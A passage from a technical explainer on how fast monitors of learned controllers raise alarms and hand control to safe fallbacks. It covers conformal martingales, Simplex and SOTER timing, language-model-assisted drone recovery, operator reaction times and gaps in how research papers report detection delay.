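With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves M unchanged, and a p-value of 0.81 cuts M to 56% of its previous value. Five p-values of 0.01 in a row raise M from 1 to 3,125. Because the best ε depends on the fault, Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

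Statisticians often describe M as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on small p-values at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A detector that raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever giving a false alarm.

This guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. Consecutive camera frames aren't exchangeable, because one unusual frame is usually followed by another. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the martingale would then keep growing even in normal driving. Their feature-distance detector therefore uses only the last N frames. Their autoencoder detector generates N random variants of the current image and accumulates the evidence over time with a CUSUM. The researchers didn't take either detector's alarm threshold from Ville's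 inequality, and instead searched for settings with an average delay below 25 frames.

They simulated 200 approaches to the stopped car. The rain exceeded the training range in 92 of them. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms in the other 108 runs, where the rain stayed within that range. If two settings tied, the table gives the faster one. Frames are 50 ms apart.

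| Detector | Runs with false alarms | Average delay (frames) | Average delay (s) | Median runtime (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance, 5 frames | 1 | 20.9 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| Feature distance, 10 frames | 0 | 17.8 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Feature distance, 20 frames | 0 | 13.3 | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| Autoencoder, 5 variants | 0 | 19.8 | 0.99 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, 10 variants | 0 | 18.7 | 0.93 | 37 |
| Autoencoder, 20 variants | 0 | 18.5 | 0.92 | 75 |

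Every setting detected all 92 runs with heavy rain. The longest window gave the shortest delay, and on average the alarm came before the window had filled with frames from outside the training range.

The paper describes all these runtimes as much smaller than the frame period, but an autoencoder with 20 variants takes 75 ms to process each frame, and frames arrive every 50 ms. If it processed every frame, it would fall another half second behind for every second of driving, and a delay counted in frames does not include this lag.

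Even short delays can matter, since a car at 95 km/h travels 26 m in a second, and the paper gives no deadline to compare them with. The averages also mix fast and slow increases in rain. If a detector responded only when the rain reached 25, the delay would be 10 frames at the fastest increase in the experiment and 20 frames at half that rate.

The evidence on false alarms is also limited. If each of the 108 normal runs lasted seven seconds, as one run in the paper did, they would total about 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour (at 95% confidence).

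A second experiment shows that unusual inputs do not always cause errors. Cai and Koutsoukos painted lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving controller. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so an automatic emergency stop would have been unnecessary in the other 36.

Later work has improved several of these steps. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) keeps the p-values and the martingale but uses an autoencoder designed for regression, where a network estimates a number. *CODiT* (2022) scores whole windows of data by how well they follow the time patterns seen in training, and combines several p-values for each window. Using more p-values improves detection, but computing time grows in proportion to their number. *CODiT*'s guarantee covers false detections but not detection delay.

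*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) addresses the dependence between successive readings. Its detector monitors a network that predicts the paths of other road users. The detector models the network's normal errors as a process that switches between hidden states, so a temporary run of larger errors can count as normal. On three driving datasets, it reduced detection delay by 15 to 35% compared with the best existing sequential detector.

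### A false-alarm limit does not bound the delay

Like the guarantees for certificate monitors, Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection. It holds for any score, even a random number unrelated to the camera image.

Even a sensible score can miss some failures. Fog removes detail from an image, so an autoencoder might reconstruct a foggy image better than a clear one. The p-values would then move towards 1, and the martingale would shrink while the driving network became less reliable.

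A latency bound therefore needs an assumption about how the data change after onset. Suppose M starts at 1, with ε = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 1,000. If every faulty frame has a p-value of at most 0.01, the alarm comes within five frames. If the p-values are all 0.2, it takes 62 frames, and if they are all 0.25 or more, it never comes. The false-alarm guarantee is the same in all three cases, but the assumption about the p-values differs, and that assumption is the fault class in the complete guarantee.

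M is also unlikely to be at 1 when a fault begins, because it shrinks in normal operation, as the tank's running sum would without its reset. After an hour of normal operation at 20 frames a second, M would need more than seven minutes to reach the threshold, even if every p-value from then on were 0.01. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this problem by discarding old frames or resetting the sum, but they lose Ville's guarantee.

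### Delay results and their assumptions

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that ordinary conformal martingales can take longer to detect a change the longer the system has been running normally. In one of their examples, when the normal period before the change is long, the detection delay is at least about 9% of that period. At that rate, ten hours of normal operation would lead to a delay of at least about 54 minutes.

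Their solution is to start a new martingale at every observation and divide the initial stake among them. The shares add up to one, so the limit on false alarms still holds. The martingale that starts just after onset has lost nothing during normal operation, but it has only a small share of the stake and needs extra evidence to make up for it. For a change after T observations, the delay is approximately

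$$\frac{\ln T}{D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)}$$

where D is the same divergence as in the CUSUM's delay law, here between the data after the change (P₁) and before it (P₀). If D is 0.5 and the plant produces 20 observations a second, the formula gives 22 observations after an hour of normal operation and 36 after 1,000 hours.

The detector doesn't need either distribution as an input, but the result holds only if the observations are independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. The formula also holds only in the limit of long normal periods, and the delay depends on D, which nobody knows for a future fault.

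Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that every detector needs such assumptions if it has to learn what is normal from the stream itself. Suppose the data change after 100 observations and from then on are identical to the normal operation of some other plant, for which the detector must also avoid false alarms. Only the first 100 observations distinguish this stream from the other plant's, and waiting doesn't provide any more of them. So a detector with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm will have barely more than a 5% chance of ever detecting some changes.

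Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, compare new data with a fixed reference set instead, so that faulty data can't gradually become part of what counts as normal. They rank each new score among the reference scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and the average rank in normal operation is about one half. The strength of a change, Δ, is the distance of the new average rank from one half, minus an allowance for errors in the reference set. After t₀ normal observations, their detector satisfies

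$$\text{mean delay} \le \frac{20}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\ln\frac{40}{\Delta^2} + 9.6 + \ln(t_0+3) + 2\ln\ln(t_0+3)\right)$$

where α is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm, provided that the reference set is representative.

Unlike the formula with ln T, this bound holds for any length of normal operation, but it is very loose. In one simulation, the scores shifted by one standard deviation after 4,000 normal observations, with α at 5%. Even with a perfect reference set, the bound on the average delay is about 11,000 observations, or about three hours at one observation a second. The simulated detector caught 90% of the changes within 72 observations.

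The bound also requires Δ to be above zero. With 1,000 reference observations, the simplest allowance for error at 95% confidence is 0.043, so a fault that moves the average rank from 0.50 to 0.54 has no guaranteed limit on its detection delay. The same may be true of a sensor that becomes noisier without a change in its average, because if the detector ranks the raw readings, the extra high and low readings cancel out. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show more generally that a score can only preserve or reduce the difference between normal and faulty data, so a poor choice of score means a longer delay.

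Liu and colleagues also tested their detector on an image classifier's uncertainty, using 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones. It detected 82% of the changes within 100 images. With a deadline of 100 images, β would therefore be about 18% for these corruptions.

If α limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the detection delay must, provably, grow to some extent with ln t₀. If a plant can tolerate occasional false alarms, its operators can instead set a minimum average time between them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas have a version of their detector for this case, and its delay does not keep growing with the plant's age.

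Both sets of results are in numbers of observations, and converting them to seconds requires care because camera frames 50 ms apart are far from independent. If engineers had to keep only one frame a second to get roughly independent observations, 72 observations would take 72 seconds instead of 3.6.

### Ranking scores and alarm times

Researchers often rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it can't show when an alarm would come.

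In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured both AUROC and detection delay. They trained a controller to land a simulated spacecraft and trained eight detectors on 30 normal flights. They then tested the detectors on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of anomaly, including noisy sensors, delayed readings, a stuck actuator and gradual changes in the craft's dynamics. Every recording lasted 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166. If a detector never raised an alarm, they counted its delay as 334 steps, the time from the start of the anomaly to the end of the recording.

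| What the detector measures | Average AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a dynamics model | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Features of recent time series | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density of similar normal data | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 261.6 |
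| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The dynamics model had the best AUROC and the longest detection delay. Its alarm threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data, and faulty readings often scored above normal ones without reaching the threshold.

The difference was clearest when the anomaly multiplied every movement of the craft by a constant. The dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27. When the anomaly affected only movements under the main engine, the dynamics model still had the best AUROC, at 0.636, but its average delay was exactly 334 steps, which means it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

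The detector with the best AUROC raised the alarm within one step on average for noisy sensors, missing or scrambled readings, and a sudden shift in all readings. High AUROC and fast detection conflicted mainly for faults in the craft's dynamics and for delayed readings.

The delays can't be compared fairly across methods because the detectors had different false-alarm rates. Most thresholds were a high percentile of normal scores. If that was the 99th percentile, even a detector with random scores would raise an alarm within about 100 steps on average. The quickest alarm for delayed readings took 73 steps and came from a detector with an AUROC of 0.533, so it may have been little better than chance. Mittag and colleagues also tested only one controller in one simulated environment. Their results still show that a detector can have a high AUROC and never raise an alarm in time.

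Recording misses at the end of the flight at least includes them in the detection time. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, averages detection time only over the failures the monitor caught. By that measure, a monitor that caught one failure in ten after one second and missed the other nine would have a detection time of one second. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports the share of failures detected, false triggers and inference latency for a similar task, but its listed metrics don't include detection delay.

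Since no detector was quickest for every anomaly, engineers may need several. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for sudden inconsistencies in a robot's behaviour with one for slower deviations in its task progress. The paper reports earlier and more reliable intervention than with either detector alone. As with the tank's multiple windows, each extra detector uses part of the false-alarm allowance.

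### Predicting crashes some seconds ahead

Some researchers measure lead time, the interval between the alarm and the crash, instead of the delay from the error's onset to the alarm. This avoids having to decide when a network's error began. The alarm is early enough if the lead time is at least the reaction time plus the margin.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to images from a self-driving car's front camera and tracks the reconstruction error over time. In 72 simulations, it anticipated 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance. It missed the other 23%, and six seconds was its longest lead time, whereas a guarantee depends on the shortest.

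*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares SelfOracle with methods that use the driving network's uncertainty and with ThirdEye, a predictor that needs access to the network's internals. SelfOracle needs only the camera images, so a carmaker could add it to a driving network whose supplier keeps the internals secret.

SelfOracle's false-alarm rate in normal driving was 1%. If that means 1% of one-second intervals, it amounts to 36 false alarms an hour. A car could slow down slightly or check a second sensor that often, but it could not make an emergency stop each time. If the alarm only prompts a check, the time that check takes counts towards the detection latency for any emergency stop that follows and uses up part of the lead time.

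## From the alarm to a safe state

Engineers can calculate a detection deadline only if they know the longest the reaction can take. The tank's 60-second deadline is calculated for an inlet valve that shuts within 30 seconds. The fastest fault fills the tank in 100 seconds, so if the valve sometimes sticks open for two minutes, the tank can overflow even when the alarm sounds the moment the fault begins.

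### The Simplex design

The usual way to bound the reaction time is to have a second controller ready. Engineers developed the Simplex design in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical plants without having to prove them safe, and it suits learned controllers for the same reason. The learned controller runs the plant in normal operation. The fallback controller is simpler and usually slower or more cautious, but engineers have verified it. A monitor selects which of the two controls the plant.

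The monitor's switching rule depends on the fallback. A drone hovering one metre from a wall is safe, but if it is flying at the wall at 10 m/s from that distance, no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch while the fallback can still bring the system to a safe state, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

This rule avoids much of the difficulty of detecting unreliable networks, because the monitor checks only the state of the plant. It doesn't have to determine whether the network has made an error or whether the network's input resembles the training data. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) recommends Simplex-style designs for robots with off-the-shelf learned components that are hard to verify in advance. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a version by Musau and colleagues for a controller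 trained by reinforcement learning, in which a short-horizon reachability calculation triggers the switch.

The monitor does need trustworthy measurements. One that read only the reactor's stuck thermometer would never switch.

### Why SOTER checks two periods ahead

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned the switching rule into a precise timing condition. SOTER is a programming framework for robots, and its monitor runs once every Δ seconds. With S again as the safe set, and R(2Δ) as every state the robot could reach within the next 2Δ under any commands, the rule is

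$$\text{switch to the fallback if } R(2\Delta) \not\subseteq S$$

One Δ covers the wait for the monitor's next check, and the other covers the wait for the fallback to act. The fallback also runs on a timer, with a period of at most Δ, so it may act as late as Δ after the monitor orders the switch.

The tank's inlet valve has to start closing by the time the level reaches 0.92 m. Suppose the monitor and the fallback each run every five seconds, during which the level can rise by 10 mm. If the monitor checked only one period ahead, it would switch at any level above 0.91 m, so a reading of 0.909 m would pass. Five seconds later the level could be 0.919 m, and the monitor would order the switch. But if the fallback had just run, the valve would not start to close until the level was 0.929 m, which is 4.5 seconds too late. Checking two periods ahead lowers the limit to 0.90 m. After a reading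 just below that limit, the monitor orders the switch by 0.91 m and the valve starts to close by 0.92 m.

A longer period Δ makes the safeguard more conservative. The monitor would have to switch above 0.84 m if Δ were 20 seconds, and above 0.918 m if Δ were half a second.

The 2Δ covers only the handover. The definition of S must also allow for the time the fallback needs to recover, and SOTER's proof requires that the fallback keep the system in S forever when started from any state in S. For the tank, S therefore ends at 0.92 m, below the brim.

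SOTER also hands control back, but only from a smaller set of states, from which the robot would stay safe for at least 2Δ under any commands. Without this second limit, the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary. In one test, a drone flew a course in 14 seconds with SOTER, compared with 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 10 seconds with the uncertified controller alone, which could lead to collisions.

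The same rule works for slower hazards, such as the drone's battery running out. The monitor takes the current charge and subtracts the most that any commands could use in 2Δ. If the remaining charge would not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the fallback lands the drone. Desai and colleagues used a longer Δ for the battery because charge falls more slowly than position changes.

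SOTER's proof treats each program's step as instantaneous and assumes that it runs exactly on schedule. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of drone flight on an ordinary operating system, which doesn't guarantee either. The fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. Each time it crashed, the monitor had ordered the switch but the operating system did not run the fallback soon enough for the drone to recover. Counting the crashes separately from the 109 successes, about one switch in four failed.

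The researchers believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The crashes are strong evidence that a detection bound is worthless by itself, because a faster or more accurate monitor would have triggered the same switch, and the same late program would have delayed it.

### Measured switching on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put more effort into the timing in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. They divided one chip between two isolated systems so that a busy or compromised program on one can't delay the other. The neural network runs under Linux on one system. The monitor and the fallback run on the other, which has sole control of the motors.

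The first test was an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and its supporting arm. When the index reaches 1, the pole is at the edge of the region from which the fallback is known to recover it, and the monitor switches to the fallback. The network gets control back only when the index has fallen to 0.1. The monitor also switches if the network's latest command is missing, so it acts as a timeout.

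The paper reports how long the parts take but gives no single figure for the time from the alarm to a steady pole. The monitor runs every 2 ms and the task that drives the motor every 4 ms, so the fallback should take over within about 6 ms after the index passes 1. If both tasks used all the time their deadlines allow, the handover would take up to 12 ms. The calculations take negligible time, at most 0.4 microseconds for the index and about 3 microseconds for the switching logic.

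The network has a much smaller timing margin. Its commands took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms to arrive, and the limit is 4 ms. The slowest of 10,000 commands was therefore within 25 microseconds of being late, and 10,000 commands amount to only 40 seconds of operation. A late command should do no harm here, because the monitor would detect it and switch to the fallback, whose timing, unlike the network's, is bounded.

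Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks the pole's present state, so a single bad command could push the pole out of the recoverable region before the next check. They acknowledge that the monitor should use a predicted state, as SOTER's does, but they omitted the prediction because time and computing resources were tight, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. These reasons are reasonable for a demonstration, but without the prediction they can't guarantee that the monitor will switch in time.

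The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its laser scanner delivers data every 100 ms, so the whole system runs at that pace. The monitor limits the rover to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is fairly close, then to 1 m/s as it gets closer, and then orders a stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered the stop within 100 ms.

This is the time to the stop command, after which the rover still had to brake on a slippery floor. At its top speed of 3 m/s, it travels 0.3 m in 100 ms before it starts to slow down. The researchers therefore set the distances for each speed limit by experiment and checked them by driving the rover towards a wall at close to full speed. The distances are specific to this rover and floor, so worn tyres or a wet surface would require new ones.

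A human operator has to acknowledge a stop before the network can drive the rover again. The time this takes doesn't add to the reaction time, because the rover is already standing still.

### Planning around a slow model

Standing still is nearly always safe for the rover, but a drone can't simply stop. If another drone occupies its landing site, it has to choose between landing elsewhere and hovering. A language model can make that choice in situations no engineer foresaw, but it may take several seconds.

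*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that lets a drone use a language model without waiting in a dangerous position for its output. A fast detector compares the drone's camera view with stored observations from earlier, uneventful operation. Recognising the objects and computing the comparison takes about 53 ms. If the scene is unusual, the drone sends a description to the language model, which determines whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which recovery region the drone should fly to.

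The planner makes this delay safe by preparing for it. It assumes that the model needs at most K seconds to respond. At every step, it plans the drone's normal route and a path to each recovery region, and it requires all the recovery paths to be identical for the first K seconds. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part, usually slowing down. The paths have not yet separated when the model responds, so the drone can still take any of them. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone returns to its normal route.

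Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen region within T + 1 time steps of the alarm, where T is the number of steps in the plan. In their simulation, the plan covers four seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the drone reaches the region within 4.1 seconds. The drone recovered in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that kept a recovery path but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a path only after the dangerous event succeeded in 15%.

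The proof holds only if the answer always arrives within K. For the simulation, the researchers assumed 1.5 seconds, consistent with published response times for GPT-4. On the real drone, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, longer than the drone's ten-second plan. They used the faster GPT-3.5 instead and set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of 500 timed queries.

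We should therefore expect one answer in 20 to be late. No answers were late in their flights, but if the delays are independent, the chance of at least one late answer over 20 alarms would be about 64%.

The remedy is a timeout. If the language model hasn't answered after K seconds, the drone could commit to a recovery path chosen in advance, such as the one to the nearest landing site. The reaction time would then have a bound that doesn't depend on the model or the network connection, and a late answer would only mean losing the chance of a better choice. Sinha and colleagues mention automatic selection after a timeout as future work.

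An answer that arrives on time can also be wrong. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. In the other 11% of dangerous cases, the aircraft would have continued on its route, and a timing guarantee does not prevent that. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so both the speeds and the error rates would need to be measured again for a current model.

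In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal flight, large models look for possible landing sites and list dangers to avoid, such as fire or people nearby, and the system stores the results. After an alarm, the drone only has to check its surroundings against the stored dangers and plan a path.

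| Step | When | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing sites | before the alarm | 5.8 |
| List dangers, depending on the model | before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 |
| Calibrate the danger check, depending on the model | before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 |
| Check for dangers | after the alarm | 0.011 |
| Plan a path | after the alarm | 1.28 |

This leaves about 1.3 seconds of computing after the alarm, compared with an average of 3.1 seconds for the GPT-3.5 query in AESOP. FORTRESS also produces new recovery paths, whereas AESOP needs its recovery regions in advance.

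However, AESOP has a proven limit on the time to safety, provided that the answer comes within K, while FORTRESS gives only average times. The FORTRESS planner tries random routes, and its planning times had a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds. If it finds no safe path to one landing site, it tries another, so three attempts would take nearly four seconds on average. The researchers prove that, under stated conditions, a path is safe once found, but they don't prove a limit on how long the search takes. A plant or vehicle with a hard deadline would need a path that is already available when the search begins, as in AESOP.

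### Operators

Many plants have neither a fallback controller nor a planner, and their alarms go to a person. Suppose an operator must confirm the tank's alarm and a supervisor must approve closing the inlet. The times below for the human steps are invented, but they are not long.

| Step | Automatic (s) | With approval (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator notices the alarm | – | 15 |
| Operator compares a second gauge | – | 60 |
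| Operator reaches the supervisor | – | 90 |
| Supervisor decides | – | 60 |
| Valve closes | 30 | 30 |
| Reaction time | 30 | 255 |
| Detection deadline | 60 | −165 |

The human steps, which the CSIRO review's detection-to-containment latency would include, take up 88% of the reaction time. With them included, the detection deadline is 165 seconds before the fault begins. A fault at a tenth of the top speed takes 1,000 seconds to overflow the tank, so the alarm has to come within 735 seconds. The float switch at 0.95 m trips after 750 seconds, which is 15 seconds too late.

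Operators have good reason to check an alarm before acting on it. The tank's detector gives one false alarm every 30 days. If a real fault occurs once in ten years, there are about 120 false alarms for each real one, and an operator who shut the inlet every time would nearly always be wrong. The false-alarm rate therefore affects reaction time as well as cost. A more sensitive threshold triggers the alarm a few seconds earlier, but the extra false alarms may lead operators to spend another minute checking.

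Human response times have no hard upper limit. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, estimates how likely a control-room crew is to have failed to diagnose an abnormal event after a given time:

| Time since the alarm | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
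| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
| about a day | 0.00001 |

These figures rest largely on expert judgement, carry wide uncertainty and describe trained crews dealing with a single event, but the overall pattern is still informative. The probability of failing to diagnose the event falls quickly for the first half hour, then more slowly, and never reaches zero. After that half hour, a further tenfold reduction takes another 30 minutes, and the next takes most of a day. The tank's operators would need 30 minutes to reach a diagnosis in 999 cases out of 1,000, but the tank fills in less than two.

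People can still play a useful part in a fast safeguard if the plant first moves to a state where it can wait. The tank's safeguard could automatically throttle the inlet until less liquid enters than leaves. The level would stop rising, and the operator could spend five minutes deciding whether to shut the inlet or dismiss the alarm. AESOP's shared path similarly gives a slow language model time to respond. The automatic step has to work without approval and disrupt the plant little enough to be tolerable at every false alarm.

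Where no such holding state exists, it is better to let the operator veto the closure than to require approval for it. The valve closes after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels, so an absent operator delays the reaction by 20 seconds at most. With the tank's 30-second valve closing time and 10-second margin, the detection deadline would be 40 seconds, and the average alarm delay for the fastest fault would be within it. But a hurried operator may cancel a real alarm, and β should include that error.

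### Drivers and UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, sets a rule of this kind for automated lane keeping in road vehicles, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on suitable roads. The regulation first applied up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car keeps driving itself for at least ten seconds after the demand before starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down and stops.

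Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to resume control, but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was between four and five seconds for drivers who had been watching the system and about six seconds for those who had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster to urgent requests, so these times may overstate how long they would take in an emergency, but a simulator can't show how long a sleeping driver would take.

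Under the regulation, the car stops even if the driver is too slow to respond. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 m in the ten seconds the driver has to respond. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest deceleration normally intended for this manoeuvre, it needs another nine seconds and 163 m. The wait for the driver therefore takes up more than half of the 19 seconds and more than two-thirds of the distance.

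For an event that the system can foresee, such as the end of the permitted road, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before it. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 m ahead. The driver must get at least ten seconds, so a manufacturer that waited longer before braking would have to issue the demand earlier.

Other hazards leave no time for a driver to take over. The regulation allows the car to start the minimum-risk manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, and requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The driver has the ten seconds only while something in the car can still steer safely. If the fault is in the steering network, the car in the earlier example reaches the lane marking in 1.4 seconds, before even the quickest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study had taken over. Handling such a fault requires a second controller that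 is already running, like the fallback channel that BMW's design has to activate within 200 milliseconds.

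## Why research papers rarely report detection latency

An engineer choosing a detector to meet a detection deadline will usually find no alarm times in the research literature. The best evidence comes from industrial intrusion detection, which looks for attacks on plants in network traffic or in sensor and actuator readings. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) covers 609 papers published up to 2021 that each proposed a detector. Only 48 reported detection delay, which is detection latency measured from the start of the attack.

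| What the paper reports | Papers | Share of all 609 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 48 | 8% |
| Time to train the detector or classify data | 136 | 22% |
| No numerical score, only descriptions or graphs | 157 | 26% |

The 136 papers in the second row give detector runtime at best, and some give only the training time. Some of these papers may also be among the 48, so the counts don't show that researchers report runtime instead of delay.

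Of the metrics in these papers, 89.8% don't take time into account. They are based only on whether the detector classifies each item (a sensor reading or network packet) correctly. The four most common metrics make up 59.1% of the total. Accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly, recall is the share of faulty items flagged, precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

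Lamberts and colleagues left out papers on ordinary faults such as worn parts, so their figures cover only attacks. Within that field, the figures support the CSIRO review's description of bounded latency as "often absent". The share of papers with a guaranteed limit on latency is presumably well below 8%, because measuring a delay doesn't guarantee that later delays will stay within a limit.

A newer meta-review, *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026), suggests that little has changed. It examined 16 surveys and two comparative studies from 2019 to 2026 and found that detection delay and false alarms per unit of time "remain rarely and inconsistently reported". None of the 18 works reported a streaming evaluation, in which the detector receives data in order, as it would in a running plant. However, the meta-review assessed reviews rather than individual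 detector papers, so it would miss any streaming test that no reviewer mentioned.

### Possible causes

Neither review asked researchers why they leave out detection latency, so every explanation is partly conjecture. The reviews do show that several obstacles to measuring it are common.

One likely cause is that researchers borrow scores such as accuracy from image classification and similar tasks, where the order of the items doesn't matter. It is well documented that these scores dominate, but nobody has tested whether researchers report them instead of detection latency. Still, a researcher who wants a familiar number for comparison has little reason to report latency too. Researchers use these scores even where they work badly. In SWaT, a popular set of recordings from a small water treatment plant, about 12% of the data comes from attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would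 have an accuracy of about 88%.

Shuffling the data makes detection delay impossible to measure, because there is no longer a first alarm following the start of an attack. Lamberts and colleagues describe a 2018 study of attacks on a gas pipeline's network, in which Perez and colleagues shuffled all the packets before dividing them into training and test sets. Kampourakis and colleagues call random splits a recurring weakness, but don't count the papers that use them. Shuffling also inflates the scores, because two nearly identical readings taken a second apart can end up on opposite sides of the split, one in the training set and one in the test set.

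An offline test on an unshuffled recording is less of an obstacle, since researchers can calculate delay afterwards from the alarm times. The result may still be too optimistic if they chose the alarm threshold after seeing the whole recording, because the detector would not have that information in a running plant.

Detection delay is harder to interpret when the start of an anomaly is uncertain. An attack in SWaT may take some time to affect the process, so the delay depends on whether researchers count from the attacker's command or from the first sign in the data. Labels can also start too late. If a sensor starts drifting a minute before the labelled start, a prompt alarm counts as a false alarm.

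Recall depends on the same labels but is less sensitive to errors in them. Moving the labeled start of a two-hour attack by one minute changes recall by less than one percentage point, but it could triple a 30-second delay. This sensitivity may discourage researchers from reporting delay, but it can't be the whole explanation. According to Kampourakis and colleagues, studies often report only accuracy and F1 even when their datasets include attack timestamps.

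SWaT also illustrates the shortage of repeated attacks. Its creators ran the plant for 11 days and recorded more than 50 sensors and actuators every second. The first seven days were normal, and the last four contained 36 attacks, each run only once. If a detector catches one of them in 40 seconds, the dataset can't show whether it would take 20 seconds or 20 minutes the next time.

That is a good reason not to claim a latency bound from SWaT, but researchers could still list the 36 delays. Lamberts and colleagues found that metrics that account for time were slightly more common in papers using SWaT than in the field as a whole. They suspect this is because the attacks in SWaT last longer than a single malicious packet.

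Researchers also have no agreed way to include missed faults in an average delay. *Progress Probes* leaves them out, while OOD-RL-Bench counts the delay for each as the time to the end of the recording. This lack of agreement might deter researchers from reporting delay, but that is a guess. They could avoid the problem by reporting the share of faults caught within a given time.

Finally, delays are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the plant and the alarm threshold. Researchers still report precision, recall and F1, which also change with the threshold, but these scores have not led to much comparison either. On average, a paper in the sample compares its detector with 0.5 earlier ones, although at least six were evaluated on the same dataset with the same metric.

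### Point adjustment

Even scores designed for time-series data can hide a late alarm. The best-known example is point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags at least one reading during a fault, researchers using it count every reading in that fault as detected, on the reasoning that one alarm is enough to make someone investigate.

Suppose a fault lasts ten steps, the deadline for detecting it is the fourth step, and the detector flags only the tenth. Its ordinary recall is 10%, because it flagged one faulty reading in ten. After point adjustment, its recall is 100%, the same as if it had raised the alarm at the first step, even though the alarm came six steps after the deadline.

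Xu and colleagues did not intend the adjusted score to be used alone. They also calculated the average delay before detection and proposed using it alongside other metrics, as Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*. A researcher who reports only the adjusted score leaves out that delay.

Point adjustment also inflates the scores of random guessing, especially when faults are long. Suppose a recording has 100,000 readings, one per second, including 12 faults of 1,000 readings each. A detector that flags 1% of the readings at random will almost certainly flag at least one reading in every fault.

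| Score | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
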